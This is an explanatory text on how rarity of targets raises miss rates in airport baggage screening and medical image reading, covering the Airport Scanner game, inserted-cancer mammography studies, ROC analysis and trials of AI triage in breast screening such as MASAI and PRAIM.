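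The phone game Airport Scanner, made by Kedlin, provided enough searches to study very rare items. Players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for items ranging from scissors and oversized bottles to guns and dynamite. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used anonymous records of these searches to compare how often each item appeared with how often players found it.

The records covered play from December 2012 to March 2013. *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (Medical Xpress, 2013), a release from Mitroff and Biggs's university, Duke, gives the total as 20 million bags, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million trials. Even with the smaller total, an item in 0.1% of bags would have appeared about 20,000 times.

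The analysis covered 78 types of prohibited item. Mitroff and Biggs classified 30 of them as ultra-rare because each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players found these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches.

About half of the bags held a prohibited item, so players did not face the long runs of bags without one that lead people to answer "absent" out of habit. In the Medical Xpress release, Mitroff suggests that players adjusted their search to the frequency of each item and gave rare ones low priority. He argues that neither overall vigilance nor how often players responded explains the result.

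A supervisor who saw only a screener's overall hit rate could easily miss the effect. The 30 ultra-rare types together appeared in less than 4.5% of bags, or about 9% of bags with a prohibited item, assuming one such item per bag. If players had found 92% of everything else, their overall hit rate would still have been at least 86%, despite missing nearly three-quarters of the ultra-rare items.

The rarest items may also be the most dangerous. Mitroff points out that officers find pocket knives more often than guns, and may become used to finding the relatively harmless item. Medical screening has a similar problem. Mitroff and Biggs put the cancer rate in mammography at about 0.5%, but architectural distortion, one specific sign of possible cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

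### The logarithmic relation

Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² of 0.92). Each tenfold increase in frequency, such as from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 1%, should therefore add about the same number of percentage points to the hit rate, although the relation must level off as detection approaches 100%.

This is more encouraging for filters than the linear relation Caruso and colleagues found between prevalence and the criterion. With a linear relation, an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% would have almost no effect, because it is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The game provides evidence from the range below 1%, which few of the pooled laboratory comparisons covered. The two relations do not conflict directly, because one concerns the prevalence of all targets and the other concerns the frequency of individual types.

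### Why people neglect a rare type

Eye-tracking research suggests one reason common items might draw attention away from rare ones. X-ray machines usually colour organic materials, including most explosives, orange and dense metals blue. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which people searching for targets of two colours also looked at many objects of neither colour. Someone searching for a single colour can skip most of these objects. In another experiment, people free to search as they liked often switched between two colours but favoured one at any moment.

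A screener who has to look for guns, knives and explosives may likewise be unable to search equally well for all of them at once. Favouring the most common types is efficient on most days, but it makes the screener more likely to miss the rare ones. According to CREST, people who search for two types of target tend to miss the rarer one.

### Objections to the game data

Unlike security officers, Airport Scanner players play on phones, lose nothing important when they miss a gun, and have not studied images of rare weapons in training. An officer knows that a bomb matters more than a water bottle and might look harder for it, even though bombs rarely appear.

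*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* varied both how common targets were and how much reward people received for finding them. When prevalence and reward conflicted, prevalence influenced search more. However, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. Importance can therefore offset some of the effect of rarity, and the stakes are far higher at a checkpoint than in a laboratory.

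In the officer studies, professionals responded to overall prevalence much as novices do, so they plausibly neglect rare threat types too. The studies do not establish how large that effect would be. The game is therefore good evidence that the frequency of each type matters, but weak evidence that trained officers would miss 73% of ultra-rare threats.

The rare items may also have been harder to see, which could have exaggerated the effect in the game. Mitroff and Biggs analysed existing play and did not assign frequencies to items at random, so a rare item might have been smaller or more like a harmless object. But differences in visibility are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because visibility would have had to follow the logarithm of frequency closely across the 78 types. The 2005 experiment with mixed targets, in which the researchers controlled the frequencies, also produced more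 misses for rarer types.

Familiarity is harder to rule out, because players get less practice with items they rarely see. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study by McCarley and others in which practice greatly improved how well people identified targets in X-rayed bags, though some of that improvement applied only to the images they had practised on. However, observers in the 2005 experiments missed more targets at low prevalence than at higher prevalence, even when they had seen a similar number of targets in each condition.

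The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers miss a rare weapon because they don't know what it looks like, classroom practice with many images of it should help. If they know what it looks like but give it low priority, they may need to encounter it during ordinary work. In either case, seeing other threats more often would not solve the problem.

### What a filter does to a rare type

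A filter's overall sensitivity does not show what happens to each kind of threat. Suppose that a type appears in a share q of all items, that the filter passes a share t of that type, and that it flags a share F of all items. The frequency of the type in the flagged stream is then:

**Frequency in the flagged stream = q × t / F**

The type becomes more common in the flagged stream only if t is greater than F, meaning that the filter flags a larger share of that type than of items in general.

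Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 items are threats, and ten of those threats are of a rare type. The filter passes 10% of harmless items and 90% of the common threats. The table compares a filter that also passes 90% of the rare type with one that passes only 10% of it.

| | All items | Flagged, rare type recognised | Flagged, rare type poorly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100,000 | 10,800 | 10,792 |
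| Threats of any type | 1,000 | 900 | 892 |
| Overall prevalence | 1% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Threats of the rare type | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Frequency of the rare type | 0.01% | 0.083% | 0.009% |
| Rare type as a share of threats | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

Overall prevalence is 8.3% with either filter, so it is not possible to tell from this figure whether the software recognises the rare type. The poorer filter flags only one of the ten rare threats for the operator, and rare threats make up a slightly smaller share of the flagged stream than they did of the stream before filtering. Automated explosives detection, for instance, could make real bombs more common among alarms without making knives any more common.

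Even with the better filter, the rare type stays below the game's 0.15% limit for an ultra-rare item. If the logarithmic relation holds for operators, the eightfold increase should still improve detection noticeably. But that prediction assumes that detection depends on how often a type appears among all the items a person inspects.

People may respond instead to how common a type is compared with other threats. A filter that passes every type equally well removes harmless items but leaves the mix of threats unchanged. In the table, the rare type makes up 1% of threats both before and after the better filter. If people prioritize types by this share, they would still neglect the rare type after filtering.

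Results from the game can't show whether an item's rarity among all bags or its rarity among prohibited items matters, because about half of the bags held a prohibited item, so an item that was rare by one measure was also rare by the other. The 2005 experiments give some reason to think that competition from common threats makes people miss more rare ones. Observers missed more of the very rare targets when they also had to look for common types than when they looked only for equally rare tools. But the tasks differed in other ways, including the number of target types observers had to remember. A direct test would keep the mix of threats constant and change only the number of harmless items.

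Threat image projection can change which types of threat screeners see, as well as how many threats they see. An airport worried about one unusual weapon can project it more often, but a filter that only removes harmless items can't make one type of threat more common relative to the others. Projection can make only a limited number of types common, however. If an airport projects threats onto 2% of bags and divides them equally among 78 types, each type appears in only about 0.026% of bags. For each type to appear in at least 0.15% of bags, the airport could project at most 13 types.

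Measuring whether this works for an individual screener would take a long time. Buser recommends about 100 projected threats per screener for a minimally reliable estimate of the hit rate. If one type of threat appeared in 0.15% of bags, a screener would have to check about 67,000 bags to see 100 examples of it. At six seconds per bag, that is about 110 hours of continuous screening, so an airport would probably have to pool results from many screeners to find out which threats they miss.

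## Cancers inserted into routine mammography

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers in their routine work because cancer is rare. They inserted known cases into the radiologists' routine mammograms (breast X-rays), much as threat image projection is used to test airport officers.

Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Screening had caught some of the cancers. Others had been missed a year or two before diagnosis, when a radiologist read the mammogram as normal although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The women in the 50 cases without cancer showed no sign of it for at least two more years.

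Over nine months, the researchers inserted these 100 cases, under invented names, into the routine screening work of 14 breast radiologists at a large academic hospital. Each case went to only one radiologist. The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case was out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

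| | Routine reading, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory reading, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in routine reading. Seven of those 15 were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight by at least one. The seven are stronger evidence than the eight that the images contained enough information to detect the cancers. If each reader had an even chance of detecting a cancer, at least one of the six would find it 98% of the time, but all six would find it less than 2% of the time.

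The seven cancers were not obvious. Six had difficulty ratings of 4 or 5, compared with three of the other eight. One of the seven was a 10-millimetre area of calcium deposits in a 56-year-old woman.

### Other differences between the clinic and the laboratory

Evans and colleagues explain why they could not make prevalence the only difference between the two phases. In the clinic, radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients, or even 10%, had cancer. In a laboratory, 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would require 5,000 mammograms, which would take each reader about 150 hours at the pace of the laboratory session.

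Evans and colleagues argue that any cause of the extra misses other than prevalence would have to make radiologists miss more cancers when they believed the patients were real than when they knew they were in an experiment. Poor motivation is an unlikely cause, because real patients should motivate radiologists more. Evans and colleagues add that the pattern of errors resembles that in other prevalence experiments.

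This reply addresses motivation but not the consequences of each error. A false alarm in the clinic brings a healthy woman back for more tests, but neither error harms anyone in the laboratory. A reader there who assumes the researchers are counting missed cancers may worry much less about false alarms. That would lower the criterion even at the same prevalence, and would also produce fewer misses and more false alarms.

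Limits on recalls could have a similar effect. Under Australian standards, screening services should recall no more than 10% of women after a first screening and 5% after later ones. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that such limits may make readers less willing to recommend recall in the clinic than in a test. If so, they would have expected more false alarms in their own tests, but they did not find them.

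Studies that compare clinical and test readings of the same mammograms disagree about which readings are better. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory. If that is generally true, the laboratory readers in the 2013 study were at a disadvantage, and the real effect of prevalence could be larger than that study suggested. But Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic.

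Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers reread 200 of their own past cases. The readers tended to find more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, though the difference was not significant. Case selection alone could explain the increase, because Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader as many cancers they had missed as cancers they had found. This made the clinical hit rate artificially low and likely to rise on any second reading. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their cases before either phase began.

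Five of Soh's readers took the test both at their usual workplace and in a laboratory. Their ratings differed from their original clinical reports by similar amounts in both places, so the room itself may matter little. However, the readers knew in both places that they were taking a test, and knowing this may have affected their ratings.

The objection that radiologists remembered some cases is weaker. The pattern did not change when Evans and colleagues removed the laboratory results for every case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic. Soh and colleagues also asked five other readers to read one set of mammograms twice under identical conditions. The readers' median hit rate was 70% both times, so a second reading did not by itself improve detection.

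Each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases during routine work, too few to estimate an individual miss rate, so Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as one observer and compared it with the average of the six laboratory readers. If those six were better than their colleagues, that alone would have lowered the laboratory miss rate. The researchers had picked the six by availability, without knowing their earlier results, and they found the same pattern when they checked only the six readers' routine readings. However, the six had made only 41% of the routine readings, which would include about 20 cancers, so the check is imprecise.

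Prevalence could plausibly explain much of the difference, but the study cannot show how much. Wolfe later suggested that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. The drop in the miss rate from 30% to 12% would remove 60% of misses, so his suggestion holds only if prevalence accounts for most of that drop and the inserted cancers, which he calls fairly subtle, resemble the ones that screening programmes usually miss.

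Evans and colleagues propose a better comparison, between cases inserted into screening and cases inserted among those of women already called back for further tests. Cancer is much more common in the second group, and both readings would be real clinical work. The comparison would also come closer to testing a filter, because the first screening is itself a filter. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, instead used mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer, and studied AI support as well as prevalence.

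### The ROC curve and prevalence

David Gur and co-workers reported in 2003 that prevalence had no detectable effect on radiologists' performance in the laboratory. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots an observer's hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible decision criterion. A very strict criterion produces few hits and few false alarms, which puts the observer near the bottom left corner of the graph. Relaxing the criterion moves the observer up and to the right along the curve.

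The area under the curve is the probability that the observer finds a random case with disease more suspicious than a random case without it. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. According to the *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer*, the area does not depend on the threshold the observer chooses.

Prevalence can therefore change the share of targets missed without changing the area under the ROC curve. For example, an ideal observer with a d' of 2.5 has an area of 0.96 at any prevalence, but misses a far larger share of targets at 1% prevalence than at 50% because it operates at a different point on the same curve.

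Gur's data, however, do not show a shift toward more misses. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, went back to the 2003 experiment to see whether the 14 readers had changed their confidence ratings. The readers had rated how likely each case was to contain lung nodules, interstitial disease (damage to the tissue around the air sacs) or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Gur and colleagues give these average ratings for the highest and lowest of five prevalence levels:

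| Condition | Prevalence | Rating of cases without it | Rating of cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial disease | 28% → 3% | 17.4 → 21.1 | 34.8 → 38.8 |
| Nodules | 21% → 2% | 15.4 → 20.1 | 52.6 → 57.6 |
| Pneumothorax | 21% → 2% | 4.7 → 6.0 | 59.8 → 61.7 |

As disease became rarer, the readers rated cases as more suspicious, by similar amounts whether or not disease was present. This explains how the area under the ROC curve could stay the same, but it is the opposite of the conservative shift in the low-prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues cite the reanalysis as consistent with a criterion shift and do not mention the direction of the shift.

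The readers gave ratings rather than deciding whether to recall patients, and they may have used the scale differently when disease was rare. A lack of feedback could also explain the reversal, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with coloured dots. In Wolfe's online study of skin lesions, people with feedback missed more melanomas at 20% prevalence than at 50%. People without feedback missed more at 50%, but the difference was not significant.

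Other work on chest images suggests that measuring only the area under the ROC curve can miss changes in how people search. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, had 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice. Fifteen of the images were abnormal, but before most of the readings the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22. Expectation had no significant effect on ROC performance, but the radiologists looked at more places in each image, and for longer, when they expected more abnormal images. This is consistent with a change in the quitting threshold, though even the lowest expectation, 30%, was far above the prevalence in screening.

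Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection, in which prevalence ranged from about 0.1% to 48%. Measured d' fell from 3.9 at low prevalence to 1.4 at high prevalence. Kundel proposes that readers were stricter at low prevalence, moving along a single ROC curve with a slope of about 0.6, rather than better at recognising cancers. The higher d' would then be misleading in the way Buser described for X-rayed bags. This explanation supports a conservative shift at low prevalence, but the studies probably differed in much more than prevalence.

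The mammography results don't fit well on a single ROC curve. Assuming normal distributions of equal width, the readers' d' was about 1.8 in the laboratory. If they had only raised their criterion until they missed 30% of cancers, their false-alarm rate would have fallen to about 10%. In the clinic it was 20%, which implies a d' of about 1.4. Radiologists in the clinic may have stopped searching too early, which could have reduced hits without making them much stricter about what they saw. Distractions could have had the same effect. The difference could also be due to chance, because the 20% represents only ten mammograms.

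### Cervical screening

Comparing two prevalences within the laboratory avoids confusing the effect of prevalence with the effect of the setting. Evans, Wolfe and co-workers did this in 2011 with cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope for signs of cervical cancer. The cytologists judged photographs of cells at either high prevalence (50% abnormal) or low prevalence (2% or 5% abnormal).

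In Boston, cytologists missed 17% of the abnormal images at the higher prevalence and 30% at the lower. In South Wales, where cytologists also had to mark the abnormality, the miss rate rose from 27% to 42%. The two groups saw different images, so their miss rates can't be used to compare their skill.

These increases of 13 and 15 percentage points are not much smaller than the 18 points in mammography. They make it more likely that prevalence contributed substantially to the mammography result, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The photographs were also simpler than routine cases, which Wolfe notes can contain many thousands of cells. Low prevalence may become a bigger problem in cervical screening as vaccination against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, makes serious abnormalities rarer.

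### Experience and high stakes

Experts can do better than novices at finding a rare, serious target among common, harmless ones. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) showed ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 lung scans each, for at most one second per scan. Participants reported which of three lesions they saw, if any. The most common was a bulla, an air pocket that is usually harmless on its own. The others were a ground-glass nodule, which can be early cancer, and an established cancer.

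| Share missed | Bulla, in 40% of scans | Ground-glass nodule, in 8% | Cancer, in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Radiologists | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The novices' three miss rates did not differ significantly. The radiologists missed the two serious lesions significantly less often than the bullas, although the serious lesions were rarer. Nakashima and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are dangerous. They also suggest that naming the lesion, instead of only answering "present" or "absent", reduced the habit of giving one common answer.

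This is some evidence against assuming that trained officers would neglect rare weapons as much as Airport Scanner players do. But the task was easy. The lesions were black, grey or white circles, larger than the surrounding blood vessels, and the radiologists' d' was above 4. Radiologists also often leave a single bulla out of their reports, so they may have missed some bullas out of habit. And half of the scans contained a lesion, so the experiment did not test what happens when nearly every image is normal.

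Practice reduced novices' false-alarm rate from 9% in the first 500 scans to 2% in the last 500, but their miss rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Nakashima and colleagues infer that the novices had mainly learned what healthy lungs look like. Radiologists made false alarms on less than 1% of healthy scans throughout. An experienced alarm operator might similarly be better at recognising harmless triggers, such as foxes and blowing branches, than at catching an intruder.

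Knowing that a target is serious may help people prioritise it over other findings, but it does not reliably overcome the expectation of finding nothing. The radiologists in the 2013 mammography study missed 30% of the inserted cancers, although they had five to 30 years of experience and believed they were reading real patients' images.

One-sided feedback might help explain why high stakes did not protect radiologists from the low-prevalence effect. Follow-up tests reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer may stay hidden until a later screening. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts became significantly more conservative at low prevalence only when they received feedback. If radiologists mostly hear about their false alarms, they could learn to avoid them but miss more cancers as a result. Alarm operators get similarly one-sided feedback,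 because they learn of a false alarm as soon as a patrol finds an empty stretch of fence.

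## Mammography lists enriched by AI triage

Some screening programmes use software to score each mammogram for signs of cancer before a radiologist reads it. Sorting mammograms by this score is called triage, and cancer is much more common than usual in the high-scoring group. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested how radiologists read a list with many cancers, first without advice from such software and then with it.

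The 758 mammograms came from routine screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half stayed healthy. The hospital's radiologists had first read the mammograms during that screening, where cancer is rare. For the study, three other radiologists read them as a single list, without being told how many of the women had cancer. Six weeks later they read the list again with Insight MMG, a commercial program that scored each mammogram from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious areas.

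In all three rounds, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests.

| | Original screening | Enriched list | Enriched list with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |
| Specificity (healthy women not recalled) | 98% | 67% | 86% |

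Without AI advice, the readers of the enriched list found 75 more cancers than the original radiologists but recalled 118 more healthy women. A lower decision criterion would have both effects, and there is no sign that the readers had become better at recognising cancer.

Calculated with the usual formula, d' even fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3. The new readers may have found the task harder because they had no earlier mammograms or patient information, whereas the original radiologists knew about past biopsies and reported symptoms. But d' may mislead here, as it can with X-rayed bags, because the evidence probably varied more among cancers than among healthy cases. Some of the cancers were found up to two years after the mammogram and may have been barely visible on it. If the standard deviation of the evidence among healthy cases was about 0.35 times that among cancers, all three results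 lie almost exactly on one ROC curve, and a change of criterion alone could explain them. That ratio was chosen to fit the results, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is possible.

The number of additional false alarms per additional cancer detected depends on prevalence. In the enriched list, where half of the women had cancer, it was 1.6. If radiologists had the same hit and false-alarm rates in ordinary screening, where prevalence is 0.6%, it would be about 260. A criterion that suits the enriched list would therefore be unworkable in ordinary screening, and probably too lax for a realistic stream of AI-flagged mammograms.

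Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and subconsciously became more willing to recall. However, false alarms harmed nobody, as in Evans and colleagues' laboratory session, and this alone could have lowered the readers' criterion for recall. There were only three readers, and none had done the original readings, so personal habits could also account for part of the difference. Two of the three co-wrote the study.

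### Advice set for ordinary screening

The researchers had set the program to raise about as many false alarms as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening. By itself, it flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy cases. Its advice moved the readers toward this stricter standard. They lost 23 of the 75 extra cancer detections they had made in the enriched list, but avoided 71 of the 118 extra false alarms.

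Seeing the AI result mostly led readers to withdraw flags. Two radiologists shared the role of first reader and dropped 66 of 321 flags in that role. The second reader dropped 102 of 251. Together, the readers added only six flags. About a third of the dropped flags had been correct.

A negative result from the program was much less reliable in this list than in the setting for which the researchers had calibrated it. At a prevalence of 0.6%, only about one in 500 mammograms that the program left unflagged would come from a woman with cancer. In the enriched list, 118 of 482 did, or about one in four. A radiologist who trusted a negative result as much as in ordinary screening would have been far too reassured. The same could happen to an alarm operator if an algorithm tuned on unfiltered alarms gave advice on alarms that another algorithm had already selected.

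The AI advice reduced the combined number of missed cancers and needless recalls from 196 to 148, although a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless recall. It also shortened the average time for the two readings from 21 to 13 seconds, so the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly. Most of the lost detections were of small tumours. With the advice, radiologists found 119 invasive cancers up to 15 millimetres across, down from 134, and 128 larger ones, also down from 134. Because the readings with AI always came second, some of these differences could reflect familiarity with the task.

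Radiologists sometimes correct software instead of deferring to it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the findings of a first reader, which was either a person or an AI program. Their odds of a correct decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI program, after adjustment for whether the first reader was right. This was mainly because the radiologists corrected many of the program's false alarms.

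In that study, 85 of the 220 women had cancer. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to a prevalence of 0.6% and estimated recall rates of 17% with a human first reader and 21% with an AI one. These are several times the rates of about 2% and 4% in the Swedish and German screening studies described below. Reweighting corrects the mix of women but keeps the radiologists' criterion as it was in the enriched list, so it cannot show how they would behave if cancer were rare.

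### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested triage in a working screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all mammograms at each level. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

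The radiologists could see the score in their worklist and beside the image. The program marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, but hid the marks until the radiologist chose to show them at the end of the reading. The 1% of mammograms with the highest scores carried a special label, and radiologists were told to recall the women in this group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

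Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported how many cancers each kind of screening had missed, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The table shows the number of women with these cancers, calculated from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
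|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin set in advance.

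The rise in sensitivity probably overstates how many dangerous misses the AI prevented. The two groups were nearly equal in size, yet the AI group had 420 known cancers and the standard group 355. If every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after two years or never caused harm, although chance could also explain some of the gap.

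The results look very different from those at Karolinska, where detection rose along with false alarms. If radiologists had lowered their criterion for every mammogram, they would not have found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms. But they might have become more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low scores, in which case the additional false alarms in the first group would offset the reduction in the second. An ideal observer would respond this way to a difference in prevalence between the groups, and the effect on the totals would be indistinguishable from a benefit of the AI's marks.

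The difference in prevalence was probably large. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that 87% of cancers found in Norwegian screening had the top score with version 1.7 of a similar scoring system. If the same share held in the Swedish trial, prevalence was roughly 5% in the top tenth of mammograms and less than 0.1% in the rest. Even a radiologist who ignored the scores would have met cancer more often than in the standard group, because two people read most of the cancers while only one read most of the healthy cases. On the same assumption, about 1% of readings involved a cancer found at screening, compared with 0.5% in the standard group.

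The trial cannot show how much this enrichment mattered, because the AI group differed from the standard group in several other ways: the scores, the marks, the instruction to recall the top 1% and the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. The score could also act as a cue that changes the radiologist's criterion from one image to the next. Randomisation makes the overall comparison fair, but it cannot separate the effects of these differences, since the whole AI group was screened under the same protocol.

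AI can also raise detection without changing what radiologists see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read mammograms without knowing the AI result. If the AI score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI as a third reader gave better results than conventional reading. The initial readers had no enriched list, so AI-supported screening can find more cancers even without the higher prevalence that triage creates.

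### The German study and its safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, with or without the AI. The program, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal" in the worklist and gave no advice on most of the others.

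The program had a feature called a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. The radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used it, and the control group of the 201,079 for whom neither did. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Before adjustment, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (1,679 cancers) and 6.0 in the control group (1,202). Eisemann and colleagues had no data on interval cancers,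 which take two to three years to collect, so the study does not show how many cancers radiologists missed in either group.

The safety net probably produced much of the gain. Radiologists saw its alert for 2,233 mammograms and changed their assessment of 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 diagnoses per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with an adjusted difference between the groups of 1.0 per 1,000.

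The other radiologist read the same mammogram independently and might have flagged some of these cancers, although Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would have missed them without the alerts. The researchers also do not yet know how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected. These detections followed an alert about a particular area on a particular image, so they do not show that radiologists became more willing to recall patients because they saw cancer more often.

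Triage enriched the mammograms without a "normal" tag. In the AI group, 1.6% of them led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% of all mammograms. Radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on mammograms for which the program gave no advice, and 16 seconds on those tagged normal. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, the figure was 23 per 100,000. The difference might mean that the tag led radiologists to overlook some cancers, but the two groups were not strictly comparable.

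This happened because the tag influenced which group a mammogram ended up in. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function and partly because colleagues could not easily see annotations made in a different viewer. As a result, the control group had a larger share of suspicious mammograms.

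Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data according to the AI result and the radiologists who read each mammogram. In a simulation, this method removed the bias from the estimated detection rate. But weighting cannot change what the radiologists knew. Those who had put aside the normal-tagged mammograms and then read the rest without AI were reading an enriched list, even though these readings counted in the control group. If enrichment raises detection, it may have done so in both groups, and the comparison would miss part of its effect.

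### Gross and net losses from a filter

In both the Swedish and the German study, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. A rule-out filter would remove low-scoring mammograms from the radiologists' work. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the consequences from 114,229 past mammograms at the University of California, San Francisco, of which 864 (0.76%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. It compares each mammogram's risk score from Mirai, an open-source model, with the radiologists' original decision.

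The gross loss is the number of cancers in the mammograms that the filter removes. The net loss counts only the ones that radiologists had caught when they read every mammogram, since the rest were missed even without the filter. If the filter removes every mammogram with a score of 0.20 or less, the gross loss is 223 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of these, so the net loss is 141.

A filter might also help radiologists find more of the cancers that it retains. Let N be the net loss, M the number of retained cancers that radiologists had originally missed, and g the share of those that they would now find. The change in the total number of missed cancers is then:

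**Change in missed cancers = N − g × M**

The filter breaks even when g equals N/M. Bernstein and colleagues tried 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% for g and used 30% in their main example. The table applies the formula to three of their thresholds.

| | Score of 0.05 or less removed | Score of 0.10 or less removed | Score of 0.20 or less removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms removed | 36% | 56% | 75% |
| Gross loss | 49 | 123 | 223 |
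| Net loss (N) | 30 | 75 | 141 |
| Retained cancers originally missed (M) | 129 | 100 | 66 |
| Prevalence among retained mammograms | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Gain needed to break even | 23% | 75% | Impossible |
| Change in missed cancers with a 30% gain | −9 | +45 | +121 |

With a 30% gain, the most cautious of these filters would remove more than a third of the work and miss slightly fewer cancers overall, but without any gain it would miss 30 more. The argument that the filter preserves detection therefore depends on an assumption about how radiologists will behave.

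As the filter removes more mammograms, it loses more cancers and leaves radiologists fewer previously missed cancers to find. At a threshold of 0.20, the total number of missed cancers would rise by 75 even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they had missed among the retained mammograms. Once the filter removed more than about 60% of mammograms, no improvement in radiologists' detection could make up for the cancers lost.

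Radiologists had recalled 9,176 women without cancer. The filter would also have prevented 2,444 of these recalls at a threshold of 0.05 and 5,803 at 0.20, assuming that radiologists kept the same criterion for the retained mammograms. A lower criterion would offset part of this reduction.

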